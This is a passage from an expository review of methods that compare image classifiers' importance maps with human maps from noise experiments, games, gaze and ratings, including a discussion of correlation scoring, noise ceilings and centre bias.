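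To test how much information the maps held, Borji and Lin used them as templates and assigned each real digit to the map it matched best. This was correct 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Maps from logistic regression, a linear classifier, didn't look like digits but classified 47.6% of them correctly. Borji and Lin take the readable maps as a sign that convolutional networks may extract features the way people do. But the less readable maps were the better templates, so how natural a map looks to people is a poor measure of how much information it holds about digits.

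The method worked less well on photographs. With CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the maps didn't resemble the classes, though they classified 23.7% of images correctly when used as templates. This may be because MNIST digits are centred while the objects in photographs are not, so the maps may have blurred, as a person's do when they are unsure where to look.

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, was harder still. Borji and Lin used a million images of smoother noise built from wave patterns. ResNet152, a large network, never used 564 of the classes, and template matching was correct 0.18% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Two other networks, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, gave all million images the same label, so there was no variation to relate to the noise and no map. The noise images were only 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had trained on 224 by 224, so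 larger noise images might have produced more varied answers. A researcher could also put the noise on a photograph, or record class scores, which vary even when the top class doesn't.

Xu, Garrod and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, used bubbles instead. They trained a ten-layer network on computer-generated images of 2,000 faces until it identified 99% of new images. Then they split each face into five levels of detail and revealed it through 200 to 2,000 bubbles, with 12,000 trials at each of ten densities. The eyebrows and nose helped the network identify the face at the second-finest level, the centre of the face helped at the next level, and most of the face helped at the two coarsest. People rely mainly on a narrow middle range of detail, whereas this network used a wide range and depended more on the coarser levels.

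*Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour, 2017) makes the most direct comparison with people. Two groups, of 13 and nine people, told apart pairs of computer-generated cars through bubbles. The cars appeared in 13 conditions that varied their position, size and rotation, with 300 masks per picture for each person. The researchers gave the same masked pictures to AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. AlexNet had not learned to tell these cars apart, so they took its answer to be the car whose unmasked picture produced the most similar internal activity, measured separately in a middle and a late layer.

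Six of the 104 comparisons between AlexNet's maps and the pooled human maps showed a significant correlation, when about five would be expected by chance at the 5% level used. A simple observer that compared pixels did no better, with three out of 52. When a car moved or changed size, the regions that helped people tended to move with the car, while the regions that helped AlexNet tended to stay in the same part of the screen.

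This is weaker evidence against AlexNet than it seems. The regions that helped one person overlapped with those that helped another by only 2% to 3% on average, so the pooled map may not describe any one person. Also, the observer in the experiment was AlexNet plus a matching rule the researchers chose, and a different rule could have produced different maps.

Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also describe a 2016 study in which Ullman and colleagues looked for minimal images, fragments of a picture that people can only just recognise. Reducing such a fragment slightly stopped many people from recognising it, but had no comparable effect on the models. In gradient terms, recognition changed steeply at a minimal image for people but not for the models. Bubbles scattered at random would rarely reveal exactly such a fragment, so a deliberate search can find differences that an average over random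 masks would hide. Both studies tested models that are now about a decade old, so their results may not apply to current ones.

### Pictures unlike anything in training

People see through fog, rain and leaves, and they have internal noise. Many classifiers train mostly on clear photographs. A field of noise or a picture full of grey holes may therefore be much more unusual for a network than for a person, and we may learn little from the network's behaviour on such images about how it handles ordinary ones. In an extreme example, SqueezeNet gave a million noise images the same label.

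Masks can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background as a balloon. Slight changes in pixel values can also cause large changes in the score, so RISE uses coarse masks with soft edges instead of masking pixels one by one. This makes false shapes less likely, but the images remain unusual. LIME's altered images are also far from the original. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that the distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's vector of pixel values.

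Xu and colleagues' results show how hard this can be to interpret. Removing the finest of the five levels of detail reduced the network's accuracy only to 97%, but removing the two finest reduced it to 16%. When they removed one level at a time, however, the coarser levels mattered more. The network may need fine and coarse detail together, or it may fail because its training included no faces this blurred. Training it on blurred faces would help decide between these explanations, but it would also change the network being studied.

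An easier precaution is to repeat the experiment with weaker noise or smaller holes. If the map keeps its shape as the pictures approach the original, it probably also describes how the network processes the original. When comparing a person with a network, researchers have to choose whether to match the noise or the accuracy. With the same noise, one may be nearly perfect while the other performs at chance. If researchers adjust the noise so that the person and the network are both correct 75% of the time, their smoothed gradients cover different ranges of images. Reporting both comparisons would be safest.

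*RECAP* (2026) uses similar noise and masks to test the robustness of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It adds Gaussian noise at three strengths, or replaces 10% or 30% of the patches in a 14 by 14 grid with grey. A fall in accuracy shows that the missing patches mattered, but not which ones. Relating the positions of the grey patches to the answers would turn the test into a bubbles experiment with only 196 weights to estimate, few enough that researchers could run it on people as well.

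*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which tests six vision-language models, instead chooses the region in advance. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", a separate network finds the spoon, and the experimenters blur it to see whether the tested model's answer depends on it. This method takes far fewer images than a full map, but it can't reveal that a model relies on something nobody thought to blur, such as the table the spoon lies on. It also depends on the network that finds the region. On HallusionBench, a benchmark with many questions about charts, that network found nothing in about 19% of cases, so the experimenters had to alter the whole image.

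### Checking a map against its own network

All these experiments can serve as a check on attribution maps that involves no people. The researcher compares a network's attribution map with a reverse-correlation map of the same network, in four steps:

1. Choose a photograph, an output (such as the score for "husky" minus the score for "wolf") and a noise level.
2. Add many Gaussian noise fields to the photograph and record the output for each.
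3. Subtract the average output, multiply each noise field by what remains, average the products and divide by the noise variance.
4. Compare the result with the attribution map, and repeat the procedure with fresh noise to see how well two such maps agree with each other.

For signed SmoothGrad at the same noise level, Stein's lemma guarantees agreement with reverse correlation once there are enough samples. A mismatch would point to a programming error, too few images or a difference in set-up. The check is more informative for methods without such a guarantee. If an attribution map highlights the dog's head, but noise on the head doesn't change the output and noise on the snow does, the map misrepresents how the network responds to small changes.

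Borji and Lin carried out an early version of this check with a known right answer. They put a small mark in the top right corner of half the 8s in the training set and relabelled those images as 9s. The trained network classified normal digits almost perfectly but classified marked 8s as 9s. Its classification images, made from pure noise, showed a strong patch in that corner. They also averaged the gradients of the network's training error over real digits, but the average showed the corner only faintly. The two maps used different outputs and different starting images, so this difference doesn't show that gradients are less faithful. A fair test would have added noise to the same digits and used the same output for both maps.

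Xu and colleagues compared their bubbles maps with a class activation map, which sums the activity in the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by its importance for the chosen class. The two highlighted similar parts of the face. This is a weak test because the activation map had only 7 by 7 cells and was averaged over many faces. Two coarse maps that are both strongest in the middle of a face will look alike even if one reflects the network's reliance on the eyebrows and the other its reliance on the nose.

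*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes a classification image as an estimate of a decision rule that makes the same mistakes as the observer. By that standard, a signed attribution map should also predict how the network's output changes on noisy images that weren't used to make the map. A researcher can test this by multiplying each new noise field by the map, adding up the products, and correlating the sums with the changes in output. This scores every method on the same scale, including methods with no theoretical link to reverse correlation.

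The reverse-correlation map is blank wherever light and dark have the same effect on the output, so an attribution map that correctly highlights such a spot would fail the check. Before rejecting the attribution map, the researcher should cover the spot, or both brighten and darken it, to see whether the output changes.

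## Human importance maps from games, gaze and ratings

Comparing a network with people requires a human map for every photograph, and most published comparisons use dozens or hundreds of photographs. Reverse correlation is too slow for this, because one good map takes about ten hours of a person's time even with coarse noise, so 100 photographs would take 1,000 hours. Searching for minimal images takes no less effort. In *Clicktionary*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) put the number of participants in Ullman and colleagues' search at about 14,000 for ten pictures.

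Researchers have mostly turned to methods in which people choose image regions, rate them or look at them. These methods are much faster than reverse correlation, because a person can point to a dog's head in a second, while random noise might take thousands of trials to reveal that the head matters. But these methods don't vary the image at random, so the resulting map may show something other than what the person used to recognize the object.

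### A game of revealing and guessing

Clicktionary is a web game for two players. The teacher sees a photograph, such as one of a border collie. The student sees a blank image and types guesses until one is right ("dog" is enough). As the teacher drags the mouse over the photograph, small squares of it appear on the student's screen, each 18 pixels wide in a 300-pixel image. After the first click, new squares keep appearing several times a second until the student gets the answer. Each square has to lie close to the one before, which stops teachers from scattering them. The players swap roles after every round, and a scoreboard rewards pairs that need few squares. In the first experiment, 46 people played for about 20 minutes each and together covered 110 images.

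Linsley and colleagues first scored the squares by how close they came to the moment of recognition. If the student got the answer on the twentieth square, the fifth scored 0.25 and the last scored 1. But a teacher who sensibly started with the most informative feature gave it the lowest score. In the published version of the study, *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, they instead averaged the number of squares at each pixel. With this change, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players rose from 0.79 to 0.88 in the first experiment, and from 0.60 to 0.79 in a second experiment with 14 players.

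The map mostly records what teachers believe will help someone else. The student's answer tests that belief, but only for the whole trail of squares, not each square. If a teacher drags from one of the dog's eyes to the other, the squares in between count too. A region nobody revealed might also have worked just as well. Pairs that needed few squares produced more concentrated maps that agreed better with one another, so some of the squares in longer trails may have been unhelpful.

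Linsley and colleagues proposed ClickMe as a successor that needs only one human player. The player reveals patches of an image to a network, which tries to classify them before time runs out, and players compete to get it to recognise the most images. This gives players a reason to learn which regions work on that particular network, so the maps could drift away from what would help a person. A later benchmark scored 84 networks against ClickMe maps.

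For the original game, Linsley and colleagues compared the human maps with three attribution maps for VGG16, a widely used image classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and gives each pixel a share of it, had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human maps. A sensitivity analysis, which estimates the effect of local changes to the image, had a correlation of only 0.03. Class activation mapping had a correlation of 0.10 in one experiment and 0.06 in the other, even though the researchers had picked the version that matched people best.

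Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and networks rely on different features. The low scores fit that conclusion, but all three comparisons used VGG16, so the gap between 0.33 and 0.03 must come from the attribution methods. If a method is unfaithful, its low score is poor evidence about VGG16.

### Looking, outlining and rating

To make a fixation map, researchers record where people's gaze rests, put a blurred spot at each resting point, usually weighted by how long the gaze stayed there, and add up the spots. The map shows where people looked, and *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why those areas can differ from the ones they used. People can recognise a scene at a glance, before they move their eyes. They look where an object is likely to be and find that it isn't there. They also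 tend to look at faces and at the centre of a picture, whatever the task.

Clicktionary maps were very different from maps of where people look. In a third experiment, Linsley and colleagues used photographs from SALICON, a dataset that estimates where people look from their mouse movements. The two kinds of map correlated at only 0.14, although the Clicktionary maps were reliable (0.85 between halves of the players). When Linsley and colleagues used the Clicktionary maps to amplify parts of VGG16's early activity, the network's accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points. Using fixations predicted by a gaze model gave a similar gain, mostly on different categories.

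In manual selection, people outline the area that matters, as Mohseni and Ragan's participants did, or rank ready-made segments by importance. Either way, the map records which parts people believe they use.

Das and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring which parts of an image people use. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question about it and asked them to sharpen the relevant parts by rubbing with the mouse. In a pilot study that Müller and colleagues describe, the maps that best helped new participants answer the question came from people who saw only the blurred photograph but already knew the answer. These people didn't have to find the answer, so even their maps partly reflect what they believed someone else would need.

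In patch ratings, people judge an image one small piece at a time. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (2021), Langlois, Zhao and colleagues cut 144 overlapping circular patches from each photograph. Nine people rated how recognisable or informative each patch was on a six-point scale, with a thumbnail showing where it came from. These ratings also record people's beliefs, and they aren't tied to any particular decision. A patch showing a garden chair could get the top rating even though the chair doesn't help tell a husky from a wolf.

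### Six human maps of the same photographs

Langlois and colleagues compared six kinds of human map for 25 photographs. One came from the patch ratings, and three came from fixations recorded in an earlier study, in which people looked freely, searched for a named object or searched for whatever was most salient. The other two came from tasks with a red dot. In one, people saw a dot on the photograph twice and said whether it had moved by a few pixels. The map shows where they were best at noticing the shift. In the other, one person reproduced the dot's position from memory, the next person did the same with that reproduced position, and so on for 20 steps. Small errors build up along the chain, and the dots collect around landmarks in the picture.

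Like reverse correlation, the dot tasks measure performance rather than belief, but the performance is in locating dots, which may have little to do with how people recognise objects.

The study included 79 new experiments with 7,810 participants. Of these, 4,050 people supplied the new maps, and the rest labelled photographs or tried to recognise masked ones. Correlations between the human maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. The three fixation maps correlated strongly with one another (0.72 to 0.86) but only weakly with the memory maps (0.14 to 0.17). Noise explains little of this difference. Given the reliability of both kinds of map, noise-free data would raise a correlation of 0.17 only to about 0.23.

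Langlois and colleagues then combined the six maps into one shared map, which captured 53% of their variance, and compared it with maps from networks. They applied six attribution methods to ten networks and also used the attention maps built into four others. Because some methods give fine speckles and others broad blobs, they blurred each method's maps by whatever amount gave the best match to the shared map. Choosing the blur on half the photographs and testing it on the other half gave nearly the same results.

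The best match, a correlation of 0.71, came from applying guided backpropagation to AlexNet, the oldest and one of the simplest networks in the study. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers. In this case, the results were also averaged over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad. Methods based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for built-in attention maps and 0.27 for class activation methods. The choice of method explained 36% of the variation in scores, while the network's architecture explained 25% and its training set under 2%.

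A ranking like this therefore reflects the attribution methods at least as much as the networks. It also doesn't show that the top-ranked method is faithful. Setting negative values to zero breaks the link with reverse correlation, so Stein's lemma no longer guarantees that the map matches the network's average response to noise. Langlois and colleagues also tested two older models of where people look, including graph-based visual saliency (GBVS), which finds unusual regions from features such as contrast and brightness. These models don't recognise objects, yet they predicted the human maps about as well as the best network maps did.

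### Gaze on a coarse grid

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran into a more basic difficulty. They tracked the eyes of 45 people who viewed 420 pictures from 12 categories, such as dog, train and bed. Each picture appeared to the left or right of where the person was looking, so the person had to move their eyes to it. For the main comparison, the researchers used only the first 150 milliseconds of gaze inside the picture, roughly the time that signals need to pass once through the visual system.

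For the networks, they used Grad-CAM, a class activation method that gets its weights from gradients, and took the peak of each map. Human fixations could fall anywhere, but the peaks fell only on a grid the size of the layer from which Grad-CAM made the map, which was 7 by 7 points for ResNet18 and 4 by 4 for vNet. Enlarging such a map to the size of the photograph makes it look smooth without adding detail, so distances between its peak and a fixation partly depend on how coarse the grid is.

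van Dyck and colleagues therefore divided each picture into 16 blocks and asked whether the human fixation and the network's peak fell in the same one. They did for 17.1% of the pictures with vNet and 11.7% with ResNet18. Random guessing would give 6.25%. Since vNet's design imitates the way receptive fields grow along the human visual pathway, van Dyck and colleagues took its higher score as a sign that it processes pictures in a more human-like way.

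Choosing the same central block for every picture would probably have matched human gaze more often than either network did. Almost all the average human fixations fell in the central blocks, so if there are four of these, the one with the most fixations would match people about 25% of the time or more. vNet's peaks were also mostly central, while ResNet18's were more often near the edges, which may be why vNet agreed with people more. Recognition accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because a version of ResNet18 with more training recognised more pictures than people did and still agreed with their gaze least.

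### Lighthouses, offices and deserts

Müller and colleagues changed the human task while keeping the photographs, the people and the network the same. Twenty-five people sorted 60 scenes into six categories three times. The first time, they just pressed a key while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their decision. The third time, they drew an outline around the relevant area. A third of the scenes contained a lighthouse or windmill, a third showed an office or dining room, and a third showed a desert or wheat field.

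The network was ResNet-152, trained on scenes, and the attribution method was again Grad-CAM. Müller and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 5% of each map and measured what share of that area two maps had in common:

| Human task | Single objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

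Two areas of this size placed at random would overlap by 0.05 on average, so the drawings of landscapes matched Grad-CAM no better than chance. The differences between tasks in the landscape column were not statistically significant. For single objects, though, drawings matched Grad-CAM clearly better than either kind of gaze did.

The photographs suggest why. When a lighthouse stood by the sea, people also looked at the boats but outlined only the lighthouse, which is also what Grad-CAM highlighted. A desert has no obvious object to outline, so some people drew around all the sand and others around a small patch. Here the overlap between the human maps from ordinary gaze and from drawing was only 0.17, compared with 0.57 for single objects.

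Müller and colleagues warn against choosing the human task that gives the best match, because that would assume the similarity the experiment is supposed to test. The results also depend on how the maps are scored. When they correlated whole maps instead of comparing the top 5%, drawing gave a better match than gaze for all three kinds of scene, and the kind of scene made no significant difference. The order of the tasks was also fixed, so people had already seen each photograph twice before they drew on it.

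### Gaze and vision-language models

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthrige and colleagues, 2026) extended these comparisons to models that write about images. The researchers tracked the gaze of 49 students viewing 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the social task, 27 students picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. In the description task, the other 22 described the whole scene.

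Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models, each combining one of two image encoders with one of two text decoders. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which processes the image as a grid of patches. The decoder was either an LSTM, an older design that generates text word by word from a running memory, or a transformer. They also included two much larger ready-made models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B.

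The model maps here are attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each location as it generates text. They can differ from an attribution map of the same model. The transformer decoders and the ready-made models each contain many sets of attention weights, so Christian and colleagues used the set that best matched the human data and checked that choice on held-out photographs.

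They expressed each score as a percentage of the noise ceiling, the best score that the reliability of the human data allows. They also scored some simple maps that involve no language model:

| Map | Social task | Description task |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 89% |
| Vision transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 81% | 83% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74% | 61% |
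| Vision transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 57% | 48% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 80% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | 94% |
| GBVS | 76% | 92% |

The models with LSTM decoders came closer to human gaze than those with transformer decoders. But their attention was spread almost evenly over all 196 image locations, while human gaze was as concentrated as if it covered only 18 to 26. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only the order of the locations, not how sharply the map favours the top ones. In the description task, the average gaze on the other photographs also scored higher than all four trained models, even though it contains no information about the photograph being tested. After Christian and colleagues removed the effect of this average, all four models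 still predicted gaze, but the best reached only 68% of the ceiling in the social task and 63% in the description task.

### How far the human task decides the winner

The human task affects the scores. In Müller and colleagues' study, changing it moved the overlap for single objects from 0.37 to 0.53. That study tested only one network and one attribution method, so it had no ranking of networks or methods that the task could change.

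In Langlois and colleagues' study, methods based on guided backpropagation did best overall for every kind of human map, although AlexNet's best correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 depending on the kind of map. The best combination did significantly better than most others on all the human maps except fixations during object search. The ranking may look a little more stable than it is, because the researchers chose the amount of blur separately for each human map, which let every method adapt to every task.

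Two of Christian and colleagues' simple maps, the outlines of people and the GBVS maps, provide a cleaner test because they are the same in both tasks, apart from some blurring. The outlines led by 22 percentage points in the social task, while GBVS led by 12 in the description task. Different students did the two tasks, but that probably mattered less than the instruction to work out what someone in the photograph was attending to.

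The four trained models kept the same order in both tasks, although extra training for the social task also changed their own maps. The order was less secure at the top: with the effect of average gaze removed, the model with a convolutional encoder and LSTM decoder led narrowly in the social task, while the model with a vision transformer encoder and LSTM decoder led in the description task. Molmo ranked above both in both tasks.

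In these data, the choice of human task can change which map matches humans better when the scores are close. It can also reverse a large lead when one map marks something that matters in only one of the tasks. Guided backpropagation and LSTM decoders kept their broad advantage across tasks. A lead of a few points on a single human task is weak evidence that one model is more human-like than another.

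None of these studies included a classification image or a bubbles image, so they can't show whether the same methods would score best against a map of what people use. A small test is feasible, since coarse noise on ten photographs would take about 100 hours of observers' time, and game, gaze and rating maps of the same photographs would add little.

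## Measuring how well a model's map matches a human map

Human maps from games, gaze and ratings cover enough photographs for researchers to score many networks at once. The score is usually the correlation between the network's map and the human map, averaged over photographs. Blurring a map or taking absolute values can change the score a lot, even though the network stays the same.

### Rank correlation and the noise ceiling

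Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the pixels in two maps, so it works for maps in different units, such as click rates and gradients. Suppose we cut the husky photograph into five regions and rank them from 5 (most important) to 1 (least important):

| Region | Human rank | Network rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Muzzle | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ears | 3 | 5 | 4 |
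| Back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For $n$ regions without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 14}{5\times 24} = 0.30$$

Whether 0.30 is a good score depends on how consistent the human maps are. To measure this consistency, researchers split the participants into two random halves, make a map from each half, correlate the two maps, and average the result over many splits. If this split-half reliability is 0.60, the network's normalised score is 0.30/0.60, or 50%.

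Split-half reliability often stands in for the noise ceiling, but a perfect network could exceed it. Both half-maps contain random error, whereas a network's map need not contain any. Researchers also compare the network with the map from all participants, which is more reliable than either half. If the two halves have independent errors and a reliability of $r$, the best expected correlation is about

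$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

This is 0.87 when $r$ is 0.60, so the network in the example reaches 35% of the ceiling, not 50%.

Ties have the opposite effect. In a click map, all the pixels that nobody clicked tie at zero, while a gradient map has hardly any ties. Suppose people clicked equally often on every pixel in 10% of the image and nowhere else. A network map that ranks exactly those pixels highest, and orders the rest arbitrarily, has a rank correlation of only $\sqrt{3\times 0.1\times 0.9} \approx 0.52$ with the human map. Both effects apply to every network scored on the same human maps, so they distort percentages more than the ranking of networks.

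### Blur, resolution and sign

Gradient maps tend to be speckled, while human maps are smooth. Suppose a network's map has a smooth part that correlates 0.6 with the human map, plus speckle that is independent from pixel to pixel and has nine times the variance. The whole map correlates only $0.6/\sqrt{1+9}$, or 0.19, with the human map. Averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the variance of the speckle by 16 and raises the correlation to 0.48. Keeping only every fourth pixel in each direction shrinks the map by the same amount but leaves the correlation at 0.19, because it doesn't average out the speckle.

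A class activation map with 7 by 7 cells has no pixel speckle, so it can score higher than a gradient map of the same network without being more faithful. But too much blur lowers the score, because it merges features such as a dog's head with the background.

Blurring a signed gradient map can also make positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 across the fur on the dog's head and is a steady +0.2 on the grass. Blurring this map brings the head to about zero, so the grass looks more important. Taking absolute values first gives the head a value of 1 and the grass 0.2, and the head still has the higher value after blurring. Click maps have no negative values, so researchers have a good reason to drop the sign of the gradient before comparing the two maps.

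However, dropping the sign can also create a match unrelated to what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. For two methods that multiply gradients by the image, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high when they used absolute values. Random weights scramble the signs, but the sizes of the values still follow the outlines in the photograph. An unsigned map can therefore match a human map partly because both follow the same picture.

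Researchers can also inflate a score by trying many versions of a map and reporting the best. Christian and colleagues scored their chosen attention maps on held-out photographs, and found that using the same photographs to choose and score the maps would have raised the correlation by at most 0.003.

### A shared preference for the centre

Photographers usually put the subject near the middle of the picture, and people tend to look there anyway. Any map that fades towards the edges therefore matches human gaze to some extent on almost every photograph. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) reports that multiplying a gaze model's map by a large central blob can raise its score on two common measures, and that the blob alone often beats some real models.

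Suppose a human map and a network map each correlate 0.5 with a central blob and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate $0.5\times 0.5 = 0.25$ with each other. A partial correlation removes the part that the blob explains:

$$\frac{r_{HN}-r_{HB}\,r_{NB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HB}^2)(1-r_{NB}^2)}}=\frac{0.25-0.25}{0.75}=0$$

Here $H$, $N$ and $B$ stand for the human map, the network map and the blob.

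Gaze researchers have tried several other corrections, including shuffled AUC, which measures how well a map separates the places where people looked in one photograph from those where they looked in others. Both sets cluster in the middle, so a central blob scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. But this also penalises a map that is central because the object in the photograph is central. In one example in the 2016 study, a model's map scored higher on this measure than the human map it was meant to predict.

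*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) warns that differences in how models treat the centre can often dominate a ranking. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) fitted a centre term and a blur to every model before comparing them, so that no model could rank higher just by having a better setting for either.

A simple control for attribution maps is the average human map from other photographs. If a network's map matches the human map for a picture no better than this average does, there is little evidence that the network uses what people use in that picture.

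### Eighty-four networks

Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They scored 84 networks against ClickMe maps, which come from the game where a person reveals parts of a photograph to a network. Most of the 84 were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others included vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and networks trained to resist noise or deliberate attacks.

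Fel and colleagues used plain gradient maps because these have no settings to adjust and work the same way for every network. For each ImageNet validation photograph that had a ClickMe map, they computed the rank correlation between the gradient map and the human map. They divided the scores by the split-half reliability of the human maps, which was 0.66 over 1,000 random splits.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the best match, at 38% of this ceiling. Its raw correlation was about 0.25, which would be 28% of the corrected ceiling of about 0.89 for these data. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%. BagNet33 also scored 22%, with an accuracy of only 63%.

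Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's maps better than the average ClickMe map, a single fixed picture used for every photograph. Fel and colleagues think the average map is brightest in the middle mainly because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to sit there. If so, the average map matches people's maps partly because it highlights the object, and a network that fails to beat it may still be finding the object in the same crude way.

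ClickMe players revealed patches to VGG16, so their maps could favour older networks like it. But Fel and colleagues found the same decline with maps from Clicktionary, in which both players are people. Networks that scored well on one set also tended to score well on the other (correlation 0.77). The choice of VGG16 therefore can't explain the whole trend. Both comparisons used gradients, though, so a fault in the gradients would have affected both.

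### Newer networks and one exception

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to networks from TIMM, a public library covering about a decade of computer vision. They found that 111 networks classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as people, and four from the EVA family did better. This time they used smoothed gradients as the maps.

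The best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet50, which captured about half the variance in the human maps. This figure isn't on the same scale as the 38% for DenseNet121, which is a share of a correlation. As accuracy rose beyond this ResNet50's, the match fell steeply. Training data and training method helped predict how well a network matched people among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones.

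Adversarial training slightly changes each training image to make the network fail, and trains it to give the right answer anyway. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that gradients of networks trained this way follow edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. This may be because the training forces the network to rely on features that people also use, or because it flattens the network's response to tiny changes, which makes the gradient smoother and the map easier to match.

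*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) provides evidence that smoothness affects the match. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output can never change by more than the input does, so the gradient can't be large anywhere. A ResNet50 built this way matched ClickMe maps better than more than 100 other networks did, although it wasn't trained on human maps. Its accuracy was 67%, compared with 75% for an ordinary ResNet50. The paper concludes that such networks capture human visual strategies better. But the constraint only limits how fast the output changes, and SmoothGrad maps of these networks were almost identical to their plain gradient maps, so the plain maps contained little noise that could lower the score.

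The two interpretations are compatible, because a network that can't respond sharply to small changes also can't base its answers on faint, fine patterns. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and this made the networks harder to fool.

### One architecture, eleven training mixtures

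Networks in a public library differ in design, size, data and training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training goal. A discriminative goal trains the network to name the class of an image, while a generative one trains it to learn which images are likely. They trained networks with 11 mixtures of the two, from $\alpha = 0$ (purely discriminative) to $\alpha = 1$ (purely generative).

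The match with ClickMe was best at $\alpha = 0.3$ and worse at both ends of the range. On five other comparisons with people, such as judgments of how glossy a surface looks, the best $\alpha$ also lay between the ends, but it ranged up to 0.8. No single mixture appears to be the most human-like on every comparison. The uncertainty shown for the ClickMe scores is based on only two training runs per mixture, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

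Chang Ortega and colleagues computed their maps differently from Fel and colleagues. Their ImageNet classifiers work on a short code that an encoder produces by compressing the photograph. An ordinary gradient map would be computed back through the encoder, and they feared the encoder would dominate the result. They instead took the gradient with respect to the code and translated it into pixels with the decoder, which turns codes back into images.

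The resulting map shows which pixels would change if the code moved in the direction that affects the classifier most. This is not the gradient of the classifier's answer with respect to the photograph, so the link with reverse correlation no longer holds. The 11 mixtures share the same encoder and decoder, so their scores can be compared with one another but not ranked alongside those of the 84 networks.

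### Do better networks look less human?

The decline could reflect the maps more than the networks. If more accurate networks have noisier gradients, their scores will fall even if they use the same parts of the image as less accurate ones.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that gradient-based maps contain more fine speckle than maps made by hiding parts of the image, and traced much of it to downsampling in convolutional networks. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the other values get a gradient of zero, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so it can't come only from what the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the pattern.

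Muzellec and colleagues then removed the fine detail from the gradients, choosing how much to remove by measuring faithfulness on a separate set of photographs. They defined faithfulness as the class probability when the top-ranked pixels are shown minus the class probability when they are removed. For ResNet50, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37, close to RISE's 0.41. The filtered gradient predicted small changes in the output almost as well as the original, so the removed detail carried little information.

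This is a plausible argument against scores based on raw gradients. DenseNet121, the best match in the 2022 comparison, shrinks its layers mainly by average-pooling, so its gradients may have been unusually clean. But Muzellec and colleagues didn't show that newer designs have more speckle in general. Filtering helped their vision transformer less than their convolutional networks, and they suspect that another factor is involved in transformers. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, also averages over small changes to the image to suppress fine artefacts, so transformers have them too.

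Fel and colleagues had a reply to this objection in their original paper. They repeated the comparison after shrinking the maps 4-fold and 16-fold, and accuracy still traded off against the match with people. In the earlier example with heavy speckle, averaging would raise the score from 0.19 to 0.48 if the map kept a sixteenth of its pixels, or to 0.59 if each side shrank 16-fold. Either way, averaging would remove most of the speckle's effect on the score, so the decline should have mostly disappeared if independent speckle were its main cause.

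Shrinking a map doesn't remove every fault in a gradient, however. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, while SmoothGrad averages the gradients from slightly different versions of the whole image. A gradient that is wrong across the dog's entire head will still be wrong after shrinking.

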